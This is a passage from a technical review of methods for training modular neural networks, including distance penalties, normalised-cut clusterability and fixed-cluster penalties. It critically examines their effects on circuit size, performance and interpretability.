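| Dense | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 13.7% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 4.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.4% |
| L1 + swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 3.7% | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 4.2% |
| L1 + distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.8% | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.9% |
| Full method | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.4% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.6% |

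Most of the improvement came from sparsity. Plain L1 achieved 86 per cent of the full method's improvement in logit difference on circles and 99 per cent on lines. On circles the full method did better than L1, and their intervals didn't overlap. On lines the two differed by only 0.05, far less than the uncertainty in either figure. Adding just the distance term or just the swaps to L1 made the average slightly worse on lines.

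Even the result for circles is less secure than it looks, because Nainani trained only one network per method. Nainani calculated the 95 per cent intervals from 50 random samples of 500 images each, so they reflect variation between samples of images but not between training runs. Liu and colleagues had found that tiny changes in the starting weights could noticeably alter a BIMT network, so another random start might have given a different gap.

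The scores are also hard to compare because logits have no fixed scale. A network with smaller weights may produce smaller logits, which would shrink the difference without making the circuit more faithful. Some of the dense network's score of 8.94 may come from this. Accuracy doesn't depend on the scale, and it was similar for the full method's circuit and the L1 circuit, at 97.04 and 96.08 per cent on images of 3s and 8s. Nainani doesn't give the accuracy of the dense network's circuit.

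The full method's circuits had about a third as many connections as those from plain L1, and nearly all of that reduction came from the distance term rather than the swaps.

But these circuits may have fewer connections only because the whole network did. As Nainani points out, networks that are already sparse produce sparser circuits. The dense network's circuits had exactly the same sparsity on both tasks, as we would expect if the search kept a fixed number of neurons and counted every connection between them. In that case, the penalised networks' circuits had fewer connections because training had already removed them, and the search couldn't have shown that a modular network needs fewer *neurons* for a behaviour.

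As in the original experiments, the distance term may also have made the penalty stronger overall, so a larger λ might have made the L1 circuits just as small. Nainani didn't compare effective circuit sizes or networks with equal numbers of remaining connections.

### Time and memory

Nainani hoped that modular networks would make the search faster, which matters because patching becomes very slow on large models. The circle search took 93.8 seconds on the full method's network, 94.3 on the L1 network and 95.4 on the dense one. The line search took 84.5, 86.1 and 86.5 seconds respectively. Nainani interprets these times as evidence that modularity narrows the search, but the search on the full method's network took only about 2 per cent less time than on the dense network.

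This procedure was unlikely to produce a large saving because it patches every neuron once, however few connections the neuron has. A sparse network therefore needs as many runs as a dense one. A search that skipped neurons with no remaining connections could save much more.

The full method's finished network took 65.8 seconds to classify 500,000 images and the L1 network took 64.7, which is also a difference of about 2 per cent, but in L1's favour. Nainani concludes that the training method affects the speed of the finished network. This seems unlikely, because the distances and swaps are not used after training, and two networks of the same size perform the same multiplications. If the timings can vary by 2 per cent for unrelated reasons, the faster search may not be a real effect either.

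The networks trained with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory as the others and took far longer to train. The swaps were the main cause of both increases, although Nainani had expected the extra memory to come from storing each neuron's coordinates and the extra time from calculating distances. The L1 + distance network therefore looks like a good compromise, since it avoids the swaps and still gets most of the reduction in connections, though its logit differences were somewhat higher.

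### Did the search find circle detectors?

The images used in the two tasks cannot establish that a neuron detects circles or straight lines. A neuron that separates 8s from 3s may respond to circles, but it may also respond to ink on the left side of the image, or to 8s as a whole. Nainani also used 5s and 6s, which makes a pure 8-detector less likely to rank highly, but testing the circuit on an unrelated shape with a loop, such as a 0, would have helped. The straight-line example is worse because it compares a 4 with a 9, which also differ in whether the top closes into a loop, so a circle detector could be mistaken for a line detector.

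Nainani didn't report how many neurons the circle and line circuits shared, or whether ablating one would leave the other's behaviour intact. Without those measurements, the results can't show that the circuits are functionally specialised. They are still useful as a measure of how compactly a network performs a behaviour.

Nainani considers superposition the biggest threat to the method's usefulness for interpretability. If training removes connections until the network uses only a few neurons, each of them may have to represent several unrelated things. A circuit of 20 neurons that each represent three unrelated things isn't necessarily easier to understand than a circuit of 60. All the tests used MNIST and fully connected networks, and Nainani left transformers to future work.

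### Growing a brain for cognitive tasks

Researchers could avoid the dispute over what a circuit's neurons do by grouping neurons by their activity before looking at where they are. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) did this with a recurrent network in *Growing Brains*.

The researchers trained the network on 20 simple tasks modelled on neuroscientists' experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks come in families that share subtasks, so an efficient network could reuse one group of neurons for each subtask. The network had 53 inputs, 17 outputs and 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid. Each hidden neuron could connect to every other and to itself, giving 160,000 weights within the grid. The penalty combined an L1 term on all the weights and biases with a distance term, which had its own strength A, on the connections between hidden neurons. The training procedure also swapped neurons.

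To find the functional clusters, the researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task. This gave every neuron a profile of 20 numbers, and they grouped neurons with similar profiles without using their positions or weights.

They then tested whether the members of each cluster were close together on the grid by measuring the clusters' average spatial size and the share of isolated neurons, meaning those with none of their eight neighbours in the same cluster. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times and recalculated both measures. The networks trained with L1 or without any penalty scored no better than the shuffled ones. The BIMT network had far fewer isolated neurons and far more compact clusters than expected by chance.

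That is good evidence that BIMT puts neurons with similar functions near each other, but not that their functions became more separate. In an ordinary network a neuron's position is arbitrary, so the clusters could only have been compact by chance, and the shuffling test was bound to find nothing there. A harder comparison would rearrange the neurons of an ordinarily trained network to shorten its connections, which leaves its calculations unchanged. If the same compact clusters appeared, the penalty would have changed the network's layout but not how functions are divided among its neurons. The researchers didn't try this or ablate a cluster to see which tasks failed, and they list stronger functional modularity among their aims for future work.

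It makes sense to want the clusters to be connected as well as similar in activity, because neurons can have similar activity just because their inputs are correlated, and such a group may dissolve when the inputs change. A group held together by strong weights should last longer and be available for new tasks. Connections in the BIMT network did weaken quickly with distance, apart from a second peak at longer range that probably came from links between clusters. The researchers did not test whether the clusters would survive a change of inputs.

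The original 20 tasks were a weak test of connectivity, because a network can solve them with hidden neurons that connect only to themselves. The researchers therefore added a harder set of 84 tasks that requires neurons to interact. The hidden neurons were arranged in a line for this test, and functional clusters were again compact.

### The cost for the recurrent network

Liu, Khona and colleagues report that these properties came "with no sacrifice in performance", or even with an improvement. They describe performance as reasonably good in the one setting they discuss in detail, λ = 0.00001 with A = 1, where about 100 of the 400 hidden neurons remained important.

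For other settings, the researchers plotted error against sparsity but didn't tabulate the error at each λ. They measured sparsity by the number of active neurons and by the total length of the active connections, with a separate plot for each. Each point on a plot is one trained network, and the best available trade-offs form a frontier. On the 20 tasks with a square grid, BIMT's frontier was better than L1's on both plots. Its advantage on connection length is less impressive, because BIMT trains directly to reduce that length and L1 doesn't.

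The distance penalty's advantage over L1 disappeared when the hidden neurons were arranged in a line. The two frontiers were then about the same for both the 20 tasks and the 84 tasks. The safest conclusion is that, at a given level of sparsity, the distance penalty adds little or no error beyond what L1 adds. With 20 tasks and a line of neurons, at least one penalised network had lower error than the network without a penalty, which suggests that mild regularisation helped. These results are more favourable to BIMT than the formula results, where the loss rose up to elevenfold, but they come from a network of only 400 hidden neurons.

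### Editing the modules of an agent

*Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied a distance penalty to policy networks, which choose an agent's actions based on its current situation. The agents learned by trial and error to collect reward in MiniGrid, a set of small worlds where they move from square to square. As described earlier, these networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and a logarithmic penalty, and they formed separate modules for movement along different axes.

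Soligo and colleagues wanted to identify modules without relying on someone to spot them in a diagram, so they used community detection, which searches for groups in a graph. The standard Louvain algorithm starts with every neuron in its own group. It moves neurons into neighbouring groups whenever this raises Newman's Q, then treats each group as a single node and repeats until Q stops rising. Because this tends to divide a neural network in the wrong places, they extended the algorithm with a measure they call correlation alignment.

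Detecting a module gives only a list of its neurons, so the researchers next tested what each module does. They changed a module's weights, ran the agent and watched its behaviour. If a module handles only horizontal movement, changing it should disrupt the agent's horizontal moves but not its vertical ones. Unlike the circuit search and the shuffled grid, this tests functional specialisation directly. It can also reveal a lack of clean specialisation, as it did in the task with two keys, where the modules' functions overlapped.

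A grid task is well suited to finding modules, though, because reaching the right column and reaching the right row are nearly independent problems, much like the formulas with independent parts that Liu and colleagues used. The researchers could guess in advance what the modules should be and check for them, which might not be possible with a less orderly task.

As described earlier, success rates fell moderately, and the fall grew with λ. The networks were too small to show how much computation swapping would require in a large model. Two layers of 32 neurons have a total of 992 possible swaps within layers, while a single layer of 4,096 neurons, a common width in large language models, has about 8.4 million.

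## Penalising the cut between clusters: the 2021 clusterability regulariser

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) penalised networks that are hard to divide into weakly connected clusters. This encourages modules directly, whereas distance penalties produce them only as a by-product of shorter connections. Researchers don't have to assign positions to the neurons or decide in advance which ones belong together. The measure of clusterability comes from an earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper superseded.

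### The network as a graph

Every neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs, is a node in the graph. An edge connects two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so −0.5 counts the same as 0.5. The graph leaves out biases and any neuron that has lost all its connections. The score is calculated from the weights alone, without any data, so it doesn't describe what the network does with an image.

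A natural way to divide such a graph is to minimise the total weight of the edges between clusters. As von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains, this often just separates one node from all the others, because a single weakly connected node is cheap to cut off. Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, solved this problem for dividing pictures into regions by comparing each cluster's outgoing weight with its total weight:

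n-cut = Σ (weight of edges leaving the cluster / volume of the cluster), summed over the clusters.

A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a cluster's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees. Von Luxburg halves the sum, but the studies of neural networks do not. The normalised cut divides by volume, so cutting off a tiny cluster, which has little volume, no longer gives a low score.

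The six-node example from the background has two triangles, a–b–c and d–e–f, joined by an edge from c to d. If every edge has weight 1, c and d have degree 3, the others have degree 2, and the whole graph has volume 14.

| Division | Weight cut | Volumes | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and d, e, f | 1 | 7 and 7 | 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29 |
| a alone, the rest together | 2 | 2 and 12 | 2/2 + 2/12 = 1.17 |
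| a, b, d and c, e, f | 5 | 7 and 7 | 5/7 + 5/7 = 1.43 |

A lower n-cut is better, unlike Newman's Q, for which higher is better. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves it, which is 14 per cent for the two triangles. Interpreting an n-cut therefore requires knowing the number of clusters. An n-cut of 2 means an average share of 50 per cent with four clusters, as in most of the 2020 experiments, but 17 per cent with the twelve clusters of the 2021 paper.

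### How spectral clustering finds a division

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to do it exactly for large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. Suppose each node i gets a score fᵢ, and the aim is to make this ratio small:

Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² / Σ dᵢfᵢ²,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of an edge, dᵢ is a node's degree and the top sum counts each edge once. Strongly connected nodes then want similar scores. Giving all of them the same score would be a useless solution, so the scores, weighted by degree, must add up to zero.

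If the scores must be +1 for one triangle and −1 for the other, only the edge from c to d adds to the top of the ratio, so the ratio is 4/14 = 0.29, which equals the n-cut. Spectral clustering allows any numbers as scores. The best scores are then proportional to 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1. They lower the ratio to 0.20, and their signs recover the two triangles.

These scores form an eigenvector of a matrix built from the graph, the normalised Laplacian, and the ratio is the corresponding eigenvalue. Ordinary linear algebra software can calculate both. To find k clusters, the algorithm does the following:

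1. It computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give every neuron k scores.
2. It treats those scores as the neuron's coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
3. It uses k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, to form k clusters.
4. It calculates the n-cut of the resulting division.

The sum of the k smallest eigenvalues cannot exceed the best possible n-cut, because dropping a restriction cannot raise a minimum. But the n-cut the algorithm finds is not guaranteed to be close to the best one. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs on which a close relative of the algorithm cuts lengthwise through many rungs, when cutting across the two rails would be far better. A poor n-cut may therefore mean that the algorithm missed a good division.

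The eigenvalues can also be used to count clusters. A graph in k separate pieces has exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero, and one in k nearly separate pieces has k eigenvalues near zero, followed by a gap. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses this gap to detect modules in networks trained to learn four independent functions.

### Why shuffled weights are needed

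The n-cut itself measures absolute clusterability, which matters to someone who wants to study one cluster and ignore the others. It can't show whether training organised the network, because sparsity alone improves the score, as it does with Q, and a few very large weights can too.

Relative clusterability compares the network with shuffled copies of itself. Each copy is made by moving the weights in every layer to random positions within that layer. This preserves the number of zeros and the mix of large and small weights, but removes the arrangement that training produced. If the real network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, that arrangement must be responsible.

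An experiment in the 2020 study shows that the absolute n-cut can be misleading. The researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. The networks did no better than guessing, with about 10 per cent accuracy. Pruning, which removes the smallest weights, still cut their average n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09. Their shuffled copies scored 2.08, so the whole improvement came from having fewer connections.

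### Clusters without a penalty

The main experiments in 2020 used no modularity penalty. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on three sets of small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. During a second phase of training, they pruned 90 per cent of the weights. They repeated everything with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on particular neurons.

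The table gives averages over ten networks for each setting, with each network divided into four clusters. Networks with random starting weights had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. The last column shows how many pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles.

| Dataset | Dropout | Test accuracy | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning | Shuffled, after pruning | Beat every shuffle |
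|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 98.4% | 2.44 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 97.9% | 2.23 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 89.3% | 2.18 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 86.9% | 2.15 | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 41.5% | 2.43 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 42.2% | 2.15 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut in every row, but most of that drop came from sparsity and also appeared on random images. The arrangement of the weights added much less, at least without dropout. On MNIST, the real networks' n-cut was only 0.04 lower than that of their shuffled versions. On CIFAR-10 without dropout, half of the real networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions.

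After training but before pruning, the Fashion-MNIST networks were more clusterable than random ones, but the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were not. Dropout lowered the n-cut on all three datasets, although the researchers had expected it to make neurons spread their weight over many inputs and so blur any clusters.

They also shuffled only the nonzero weights, leaving the zeros in place, to test whether the n-cut depends on which connections survive or on how strong they are. For MNIST with dropout, the average n-cut was about 1.90, compared with 1.84 for the real networks and 2.04 for the full shuffles. The choice of surviving connections therefore explains about two thirds of the difference between the real and fully shuffled networks.

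None of these networks was close to modular. Even in the best row, dividing 1.73 by the four clusters shows that 43 per cent of an average cluster's connection weight leaves it, and the study describes the networks as still rather monolithic. A network can be more clusterable than its shuffled versions and still be far too interconnected to study one cluster at a time, which helps reconcile the study's title with the finding in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, 2024) that pretrained models are "highly unclusterable".

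The clusters also may not reflect meaningful parts of the task. In another experiment, networks memorised random labels for 3,000 random images. After pruning, their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as that of the Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled versions. Random labels have no subtasks for modules to specialise in, so learning can evidently produce clusters even when the task has no such parts.

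### Two clusters, or two halves of the layers

The results also depended on the number of clusters. Seven or ten clusters gave much the same pattern as four. With two, none of the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles, and the networks' n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33.

Those numbers may arise because the easiest way to cut such a network in two is between layers, with the pixels and the first hidden layer on one side and the later layers on the other. If every weight had the same size, that division would have an n-cut of 0.34, whatever the network had learned. Shuffling within layers would barely change that value. The two "modules" would then be early and late processing, a division which is already clear from the architecture. The n-cut does not distinguish such a division from one that separates parallel computations.

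Using raw weights as edges also makes the n-cut depend on how each neuron's weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, where neurons only set negative values to zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the n-cut but not what the network computes. A penalty on this graph needs some protection against such rescaling, or training could lower the penalty without separating the clusters.

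### The regulariser

The 2020 study ended with the question of whether one could regularise for modularity directly. Filan and colleagues did so with a penalty based on the graph's eigenvalues. The n-cut, like Q, depends on a discrete choice of groups, but the eigenvalues generally change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can optimise them. Pushing the smallest eigenvalues towards zero brings the graph closer to splitting into separate pieces.

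The effect on a single connection follows from the ratio above. Call the eigenvalue μ, and scale its eigenvector u so that Σ dᵢuᵢ² = 1. Strengthening the edge between i and j slightly changes the eigenvalue at the rate

(uᵢ − uⱼ)² − μ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²).

In the six-node graph, the derivative of the eigenvalue with respect to an edge's weight is +0.124 for the edge between the triangles, −0.041 for the edge from a to b and −0.011 for the edge from a to c. Gradient descent on the eigenvalue therefore weakens the edge between the triangles and strengthens the edges within them, whereas L1 would have penalised all seven edges equally.

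Unlike L1, the penalty also stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same number, because the eigenvalues don't change. It therefore doesn't push the weights to be smaller overall, only to change their relative sizes. As training proceeds, the eigenvectors show which groups are currently easiest to separate, and the penalty separates them further. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose the clusters, but an accidental division early in training could become permanent.

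### Starting the network in clusters

The paper's other method, clusterable initialisation, changes the starting weights instead of the loss. It assigns neurons to groups and makes the weights stronger within groups than between them. Training then proceeds as usual, with no λ to choose and no eigenvectors to calculate.

The formula for the n-cut determines how uneven the weights must be. Suppose a network has four clusters, each with a quarter of every layer, and the average weight between clusters is r times the average weight inside them. Its n-cut is 4 × 3r/(1 + 3r). At r = ½ the n-cut is 2.4, no better than spectral clustering finds in networks with ordinary random weights. At r = ¼ it is 1.71, about the level of the most clusterable networks of 2020.

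Nothing in this approach maintains the clusters, so gradient descent can build a strong connection between two of them if that lowers the task loss. The clusters are also arbitrary, because the researcher chooses them before the network has learned anything, and what the network learns then has to fit them.

### What the interventions achieved

Filan and colleagues report that their methods made multi-layer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) more clusterable with little reduction in accuracy. This is encouraging, but accuracy can miss some loss of performance, as it could with BIMT, and the claim covers only this simple architecture.

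A clusterability penalty is worth its extra computation only if it does better than techniques that people already use for other reasons, so dropout is a useful baseline. In the 2020 experiments, dropout lowered the n-cut after pruning by 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST and reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the n-cut by 0.22 and accuracy rose slightly.

The paper didn't show that the regularised networks were easier to understand. Filan and colleagues hoped that clusterability would let engineers divide networks into meaningful clusters, but they showed only that the networks could be divided. The 2020 study also included the caveat that it provided "almost no understanding of the specific function" of its modules. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, later tested whether clusters in image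 classifiers have specialised functions.

### The price of eigenvectors

Shi and Malik note that calculating all the eigenvectors of a graph with N nodes takes on the order of N³ operations. In a network with a fixed number of equally wide layers, N is proportional to the width, so doubling the width multiplies this computation by eight. The computation for an ordinary training step grows only fourfold, because it is proportional to the number of weights. The penalty therefore takes up a larger share of the training computation as the network gets wider.

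The 2020 networks had 1,818 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, so N³ was about 6 billion. Widening the four hidden layers from 256 to 4,096 neurons each would raise the total to 17,178. N³ would grow about 840-fold, while the number of weights would grow 134-fold.

The penalty needs only a few eigenvectors, however, and iterative methods can find them by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the graph's matrix. Each multiplication uses every connection once, so the computation it takes also grows fourfold when the width doubles. The number of multiplications depends on the gap after the k-th eigenvalue, and von Luxburg notes that a small gap makes convergence slow. An unclusterable network has no clear gap, so the calculation is likely to be slowest at the start of training, before the penalty has made the network more clusterable. Pruned networks have far fewer connections, which makes each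 multiplication faster, but this helps only after pruning.

Later researchers reduced the problem by applying spectral clustering to the weights of a single layer, or avoided it by fixing the clusters before training. With fixed clusters, a penalty such as the "clusterability loss" in *Modular Training of Neural Networks* (2025) can compare the weights within clusters to the weights between them without computing eigenvectors.

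## Penalising weights between fixed clusters, from CIFAR-10 to Gemma

Researchers can also decide before training which neurons belong together, then penalise the connections between the groups. Golechha, Dylan Cope and Nandi Schoots applied such a penalty to small image classifiers in 2024. Golechha, Schoots and three new co-authors then extended the work to language models. The penalty moved almost all the weight inside the groups, but the researchers changed their minds about whether this made the networks easier to interpret.

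### Measuring the weight inside clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measure clusterability separately for each weight matrix. They divide the neurons on the input side of the matrix into k clusters, do the same on the output side, and pair the clusters, so that each module has some input neurons and some output neurons. Clusterability is the share of the squared weight that lies inside modules:

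C = Σ wᵢⱼ² for i and j in the same module / Σ wᵢⱼ² for all i and j.

C is 1 if no weight connects different clusters. With k equal clusters, C is about 1/k if the weights are unrelated to the clustering.

The matrix below connects four input neurons to four output neurons. Module A has the first two of each, and module B has the last two.

| | Output 1 (A) | Output 2 (A) | Output 3 (B) | Output 4 (B) |
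|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (A) | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 (A) | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Input 3 (B) | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Input 4 (B) | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The squared weights add up to 1.41 inside A, 1.59 inside B and 1.00 between the modules, so C = 3/4 = 0.75.

The clusterability loss pushes C up during training. In this matrix, shrinking a crossing weight of 0.5 raises C three times as fast as enlarging an inside weight of 0.5. For weights of equal size, the ratio of these rates is C to 1 − C, so the penalty concentrates more on the crossing weights as C approaches 1. Like L2, it shrinks each crossing weight in proportion to its size, so these weights get smaller without reaching zero.

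Anyone repeating the experiments would have to resolve some inconsistencies in the write-up. Golechha and colleagues subtract the clusterability term from the task loss in one formula and add it in another. The term should be subtracted if it is C and added if it is 1 − C. They also give λ as 40 in the text and 20 in the list of settings, although they found the results were stable across different values.

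Squaring the weights fixes a problem with the earlier version of the penalty, the enmeshment loss. Golechha defined the enmeshment score with the raw weights, which can cancel out because some are negative. In the matrix above, the raw weights inside the modules add up to 2.6 and all the weights add up to 4.0, which gives a score of 0.65. Reversing the signs of the crossing weights 0.5 and 0.6 would raise the score to 1.44, although the connections between the modules would be as strong as before. C would stay at 0.75. If the code followed the printed formula, the score of 0.99 that Golechha reported after training doesn't prove that the modules were separate. (The name is also confusing, since a high enmeshment score was supposed to mean that the clusters were *less* enmeshed.)

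Like the normalised cut, C is sensitive to rescaling. In the example, multiplying the weights into output neuron 2 by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 would raise C from 0.75 to 0.93, because most of the squared weight into that neuron comes from its own module. In a ReLU network without biases, the outputs would stay the same. The rescaling also changes C in the next layer, so training can't necessarily raise C this way in every layer, but a high C alone doesn't prove that the modules have stopped exchanging information.

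### Why the clusters can be arbitrary

In 2024, Golechha trained each network for one epoch (one pass through the data), then looked for clusters using a form of spectral clustering adapted from *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). Golechha then trained each network for ten more epochs with the penalty. The aim was to let important connections form before building the modules around them.

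Golechha also tested grouping weights by their gradients, since weights that change together during training may belong to the same circuit. Golechha and colleagues later reported that this gave slightly better starting clusters, but that the advantage disappeared once they trained with the penalty. They therefore stopped looking for clusters and cut each layer into equal blocks of consecutive neurons, usually applying the penalty from the first training step.

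It doesn't matter which neurons the researcher groups together, because neurons in a hidden layer have no roles before training. If the best modular solution has one module for animals and another for vehicles, renumbering the neurons gives an equally good solution with the animal module in a different cluster. The researcher still has to choose the number and sizes of the clusters, and a task with one large part and three small ones may fit badly into four equal clusters.

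The argument is weaker for a trained language model. Its neurons already have roles, so grouping consecutive neurons into blocks will split existing circuits. Fine-tuning (further training) then has to rebuild those circuits inside the blocks or make the model work without them.

Fixed clusters also make the penalty quick to compute. Calculating C uses each weight only once, so, unlike calculating eigenvectors, it doesn't take up a growing share of the computation as networks get wider.

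### How modular the networks became

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, for two epochs with different numbers of clusters.

| Clusters | C expected by chance | C before fine-tuning | C after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

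With four or more clusters, the original model was no more modular than chance. Two epochs of training with the penalty made it far more modular, as intended.

A C of 0.97 overstates the separation, though, because squaring makes small weights count for very little. With four clusters, three quarters of the connections run between modules. If those connections hold 3.4 per cent of the squared weight, a typical weight between modules is about a ninth the size of a typical weight within a module. But there are three times as many weights between modules, so about a quarter of the total *absolute* weight would still cross between them, assuming the two sets of weights have similarly shaped distributions. The normalised cut uses absolute weights, so it would make the same network look much less modular.

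The cleanest result came from a transformer with one layer and four attention heads that learned addition modulo 113. It solved the task completely, and every component reached almost perfect clusterability. Its embeddings had the same pattern of frequencies as those of an ordinary transformer from earlier work, which represents numbers as angles on circles and adds them by combining the angles. An explanation of the modular network might therefore also apply to an ordinary one. By contrast, Liu reported that BIMT had produced a different algorithm for modular addition.

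The comparison of embeddings doesn't show how the modules divide the work. Each module could handle different frequencies, or all of them could contribute to every frequency. Golechha and colleagues argue that the network is easier to interpret because someone looking for circuits has fewer connections to search, but they don't identify a separate function for each module.

The researchers applied the penalty to the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. MLPs are the fully connected parts of a transformer, and each has one matrix leading in and another leading out. The researchers trained individual matrices until C stopped rising or performance started to fall. In every layer but the first, the matrix leading in could reach a higher C than the one leading out, so how modular a matrix can become depends on where it is in the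 model.

The penalty on GPT-2 also didn't apply to the attention heads. They can still combine information from anywhere in the residual stream, including the outputs of different modules, so even a C of 1 in every MLP wouldn't divide the model into four separate networks.

### Do modules reduce the number of activation patterns?

Golechha and colleagues give two mathematical arguments that modular networks should be simpler. The first concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron either passes its input forward (on) or outputs zero (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is one linear formula. Inputs that produce the same pattern form a region called a polytope, and a network with fewer polytopes is simpler in the sense that it has fewer linear pieces.

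A layer of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 neurons. Golechha and colleagues count a modular layer's patterns by adding up those of its modules. Four modules of 16 neurons have 2¹⁶ patterns each, so by this method the layer would have only 262,144.

But the modules all run on every input, so their numbers of patterns should be multiplied. If a layer of four neurons is split into two modules, each module has four patterns: both neurons on, both off, or either one on alone. Any pattern in the first module can occur with any pattern in the second, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, the same maximum as for an undivided layer. Adding 4 + 4 gives eight, which leaves out half the combinations. With four modules of 16 neurons each, multiplying gives 2⁶⁴ again, so dividing the layer into modules doesn't reduce the maximum.

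Another reason modularity can reduce the number of regions is that each neuron receives fewer inputs. Eight ReLU neurons with four shared inputs can divide the input space into at most 163 regions. If they form two modules, each with four neurons and two inputs of its own, each module can create at most 11 regions, which gives at most 11 × 11 = 121 combined. This reduction is hardly exponential, and it disappears when every module has at least as many inputs as neurons, as in a 64 × 64 layer with four equal clusters.

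The sum is a useful measure of the work left for a researcher. If the modules are independent, someone can study the 65,536 patterns of one module, then those of the next, and never look at the combinations. That is a good reason to want modules, but it doesn't mean the network has learned a simpler function.

### Do modules hold fewer features?

The second argument concerns superposition, which works best when the features' directions are nearly at right angles. Golechha and colleagues estimate how many such directions fit using the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about moving points into a space with fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. In the form they use, m points will fit into n dimensions with an error of at most ε if

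n > 8 ln(m) / ε², or equivalently m < e^(ε²n/8).

Here ε is a fraction between 0 and 1. The number of points grows exponentially with n, so four narrow modules should have room for far fewer nearly orthogonal features than one wide layer. But Golechha and colleagues leave out the factor ε²/8 and use eⁿ to compare the two, which completely changes the result at a width of 64, the width of the layers in their image classifiers.

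| | One layer of 64 neurons | Four modules of 16, added up |
|---|---|---|
| Without the factor ε²/8 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 36 million |
| With the factor, at ε = 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Exactly orthogonal directions | 64 | 64 |

With the factor included, the lemma guarantees room for only seven directions in a layer that has room for 64, one for each neuron. It guarantees more than 64 only if ε is above about 0.72, when the directions are no longer usefully close to orthogonal. For a module of 16 neurons, it never guarantees as many as 16. The bound is too weak to be informative about layers this small.

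The lemma would be more useful at the width of a large language model. With 4,096 neurons and ε = 0.25, it guarantees room for about 8 × 10¹³ directions, compared with about 12,000 in total for four separate modules of 1,024 neurons. Even there, the comparison assumes that each feature stays inside one module, although a feature can be a direction that runs across several. The lemma also gives only a lower bound on how many directions can fit, so a smaller figure for the modular layer doesn't prove that it holds fewer features.

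Golechha and colleagues hoped that modularity would exponentially shrink the search space for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split a layer's activations into separate features, but they left that experiment to future work. Narrower modules might not help, because a task that requires many features could force a module to pack them more tightly.

### Smaller circuits, and where the savings may come from

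Better evidence comes from measuring effective circuit size. For each class of image, Golechha and colleagues removed weights step by step as long as the network's loss and accuracy on that class held up, then counted the remaining parameters. They did this only for small models because the pruning takes too much computation for larger ones.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had 33 to 90 per cent more parameters than the modular network's, depending on the class, with a plain average of 61.25 per cent over the ten classes. The modular circuits were about 37 per cent smaller than the ordinary ones. On MNIST, the ordinary circuits had 8 to 68 per cent more parameters, with an average of 37.5 per cent.

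This was the most promising result of the 2024 work, and the later versions kept it. But some of the reduction may follow directly from the penalty. The clustered layer in the CIFAR-10 network has 64 inputs and 64 outputs, or 4,096 weights. In the third version of the paper, the researchers mistakenly describe only 1,024 of these as penalised. That is the number of weights inside the four modules, which have 16 × 16 = 256 weights each. The penalty shrinks the other 3,072 weights, which run between modules.

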